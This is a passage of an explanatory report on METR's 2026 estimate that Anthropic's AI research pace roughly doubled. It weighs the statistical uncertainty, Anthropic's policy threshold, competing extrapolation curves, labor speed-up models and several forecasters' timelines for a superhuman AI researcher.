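The models in the previous section require the forecaster to assume how much AI speeds up AI research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small METR team tried to measure this speed-up at Anthropic by examining the company's benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, its training compute and its staffing, and by interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Forecasters disagree about what follows from that figure, largely because they extend it with different curves.

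### How firm the doubling is

The estimate rests partly on a slope ratio like those Anthropic had calculated for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR had more models to fit. In its main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to fit, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). When METR changed its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Much of the measured acceleration can therefore appear or disappear depending on how the index spaces its scores.

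The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster, and the ratio falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree about the doubling.

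Results from unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. A single jump at Mythos Preview could still explain the results from the public Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that a single jump no longer explains the results.

Even so, 1.9 is roughly an average over a year, so the pace going into 2027 depends heavily on how the speed-up happened. If the pace jumped to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and stayed there, it would still be 1.9 times that level in October 2026. If it rose exponentially from the old level, the same average would put it at about 3.2 times that level by October 2026.

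METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

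### A policy threshold made of two slopes

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches this threshold only if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

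This kind of threshold has all the weaknesses of a slope ratio. Anthropic's public August risk report put the gain from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. METR's uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

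The word "expect" also makes the threshold depend on a growth curve. A company now moving at 1.7 times its old pace has met the threshold if it expects the pace to keep rising, but not if it treats the gain as a one-off. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that observed progress was already fast enough to meet it. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

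### Three ways to continue from a doubled pace

The table shows how much progress, in years at the old pace, would follow if METR is right that the pace has doubled. In the last row, the pace starts at twice the old level and rises smoothly, doubling each year, so progress after t years is 2 × (2^t − 1)/0.693.

| Pace from now on | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
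| Falls back to the old pace after a year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Stays doubled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Doubles again each year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 20.2 |

These paths will be hard to tell apart over the next few months. At Anthropic's old slope of 13.6 AECI points a year, the accelerating path is only about 2.7 points ahead of the steady one after six months, while the interval around Claude Mythos 5's score was 8 points wide. After a year the gap is about 12 points, which should be easy to see, but by then the most aggressive forecasts will already have reached their target dates.

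Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives dates for two of these paths. If the doubling is a one-time gain, reasonable extrapolations put superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. If a fourfold and then an eightfold speed-up follow, 2027 becomes more plausible. The 2027 date depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, which a single measured doubling cannot establish.

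### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labor

Cotra uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. If training compute keeps to its old trend, algorithmic efficiency has to supply the whole increase. To double the overall rate of progress, efficiency must grow 1 + 1/s times as fast, where s is the share of progress it normally supplies. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

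Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their own speed has to rise by more than efficiency does. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that weights labor and compute equally, which makes the speed-up in labor the square of the speed-up in efficiency, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the current speed-up in labor is about 10 times. She means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, which would help far more than having ten times as many researchers.

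The range for the labor speed-up depends on the formula. In July, Kwa used a labor weight of 0.55 and calculated that doubling the pace of research and development would take a labor speed-up of about 3.5 times. With that weight, Cotra's range becomes 3.5 to 7.4. If AI labor substitutes less easily for compute, with an elasticity of 0.8 and equal weights, the range becomes 4.6 to 14. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor could at most double the research input, so AI labor could not have produced the overall speed-up by itself. In every version where it could have, researchers have sped up considerably more than overall progress. That part of Cotra's argument does not depend on which curve future progress follows.

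Direct evidence on the size of the labor speed-up is poor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff put the speed-up at 12-fold in October, an estimate that METR treated as very loose evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and framing, and warned that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Kwa started instead from the amount of code merged by Anthropic's contributors, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output rose by a factor of √8, or 2.8. The result hardly changes across a wide range of elasticities, because a larger coding speed-up goes with a lower value for extra code. A version of the model that separates routine from important code gives 1.8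 to 2.1 if AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. These figures are well below 10, but they cover an earlier period and count only help with coding.

### What compounding adds

Cotra also points out that the labor speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose headcount is constant, research compute triples each year, and this growth in compute was just enough to sustain the old pace. By the research equation from the previous section, keeping efficiency growth at twice its old rate then requires the labor speed-up to triple every year, and keeping it at three times the old rate requires the speed-up to grow ninefold every year.

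If the speed-up in labor stayed at tenfold, overall progress would therefore slow down again. The "stays doubled" row in the table already assumes that the amount AI helps grows exponentially. Anthropic staff estimated that AI multiplied their output by about 4 in the spring and 12 in October, which is six- to sevenfold growth a year. But those estimates come from different polls and may not be comparable.

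Cotra expects better models to speed researchers up further, which would help them produce the next models sooner. She writes that a naive extrapolation of this loop implies superintelligence within a year. The choice of curve affects this conclusion much more than it affects the estimate of labor, as the next table shows. Nobody knows how far away superintelligence is, so the table uses two illustrative distances.

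| Pace, starting at twice the old level | Time to cover 5 years of old-pace progress | Time to cover 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back after a year | 4 years | 9 years |
| Stays doubled | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Doubles every year | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Doubles every 6 months | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| Doubles every 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |

Reaching superintelligence within a year requires either that AI is already close to it or that compounding is much faster than a doubling each year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes compounding more plausible but does not establish how fast it will be. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

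### The AI Futures Project's new dates

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, again brought forward the *AI 2027* group's forecast dates. It attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress to AI. (If AI caused 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That estimate puts progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

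Their main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The group estimated its date in several ways:

| Method | Assumption about growth | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace continues without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | The recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
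| Research uplift per ECI point | The extra uplift that each point brings rises linearly | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of labor uplift | Exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Better AI speeds up its own development | February 2027 |

The dates differ by about a year and a half. Even the methods that assume no further acceleration give 2027 or 2028, so the forecast of early automation does not require an intelligence explosion. The agreement counts for less because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on staff surveys. The exponential method gives a later date than the linear ones because it extends a different quantity.

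The February date comes from a small part of the model's original range. The forecasters discarded every simulation that did not match the measured speed-up, which left combinations of parameters they had considered unlikely in August. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later.

A straight line and an exponential curve both fit the two values exactly, but they lead to very different forecasts. The gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, rose from 0.2 in May 2026 to 0.7 in November. If the gain grew linearly, the speed-up would reach 2.7-fold in November 2027. If it grew exponentially, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumed for coding uplift, the speed-up would reach 9.6-fold.

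All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The second forecast depends much more on compounding, because it leaves little time between automating AI research and mastering everything else.

Others who took the findings seriously predicted later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and says that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, though he considers 2027 plausible.

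### Davidson's feedback loop

In Davidson's view, the same evidence can strongly support early automation but only moderately support an explosion. AI is better at research than he had realized and is improving faster, so less work remains before full automation and developers are getting through it faster. The conclusion about early automation holds for any curve that continues the recent pace for a year or two.

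An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating after automation, even without more compute. In Davidson's feedback loop, better models provide more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress accelerates only if these three steps together are strong enough, meaning that r is above 1.

He changed his mind most about the first step, because a moderate rise in ECI had brought a large rise in useful labor. On the second step, a doubling without a matching increase in compute rules out the strictest bottleneck views, in which extra labor hardly helps. But a bottleneck could still appear later. Anthropic has so far seen roughly a tenfold increase in labor, and the Cobb-Douglas formula and one with an elasticity of 0.8 give nearly the same results until the increase is much larger.

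Davidson also thinks many algorithmic gains may depend on larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if developers had to stop scaling up. He only slightly raised his estimate for the third step, the effect of research effort on capability. Some recent gains came from the unusual productivity of reinforcement learning rather than from more research effort. He is still unsure whether an explosion will happen. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

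### Other explanations for the speed-up

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then became more skeptical. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), his main alternative explanation for the speed-up is compute for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but did not rule out experiment compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, twice the usual experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 30% of a doubling in speed.

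Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably did increase its compute, because more productive researchers can make better use of experiments. AI would then have indirectly caused the increase. This matters for takeoff speed because a feedback loop that needs more chips in every round cannot run as fast as one that needs only better software.

He also doubts the reported gains in labor. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, he calculates that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than do without the best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a labor speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%.

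The 91% depends heavily on the formula. With equal weights, a sevenfold speed-up would offset a 73% cut in compute if the elasticity is 0.8, but only a 46% cut if it is 0.5. The conversion of the 30% answer depends less on the formula, because the formulas give similar results for small changes. But GPT-5.2 already helped researchers, so the survey measures only the gain over that older model. It also covers OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

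Tadepalli had considered Google DeepMind out of the race because its internal models seemed weaker, but its public models have since caught up. This is another reason to doubt that AI assistance is now the main source of progress, because if it were, the companies with the best internal models should have widened their lead. Tadepalli concedes that a gap between internal models may remain.

### Tasks without quick feedback

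METR's doubling applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the acceleration was mostly in engineering execution rather than research judgment. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more. Researchers still have to choose which ideas to test and wait for training runs to finish.

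Progress on less clearly specified work has been slower. METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed useful, even though Kinniment and colleagues measured rapid growth in time horizons on checkable tasks that same month. Linch takes the acceleration as evidence that AI research is more like mathematics than like running a business, which current models cannot do independently. If so, AI could automate AI research even if its judgment is poor in other kinds of work. Tadepalli replies that people with long timelines usually expect the obstacle to come after that, when developers have to collect data in other fields. METR's evidence does not cover this data collection.

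Such work could limit the speed-up even within AI research. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, researchers finish 3.6 times as fast. Making the 80% instantaneous would raise the speed-up only to fivefold. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if less than a tenth of the original work still takes as long as before. The reported 12-fold gain would require that share to be below about 8%.
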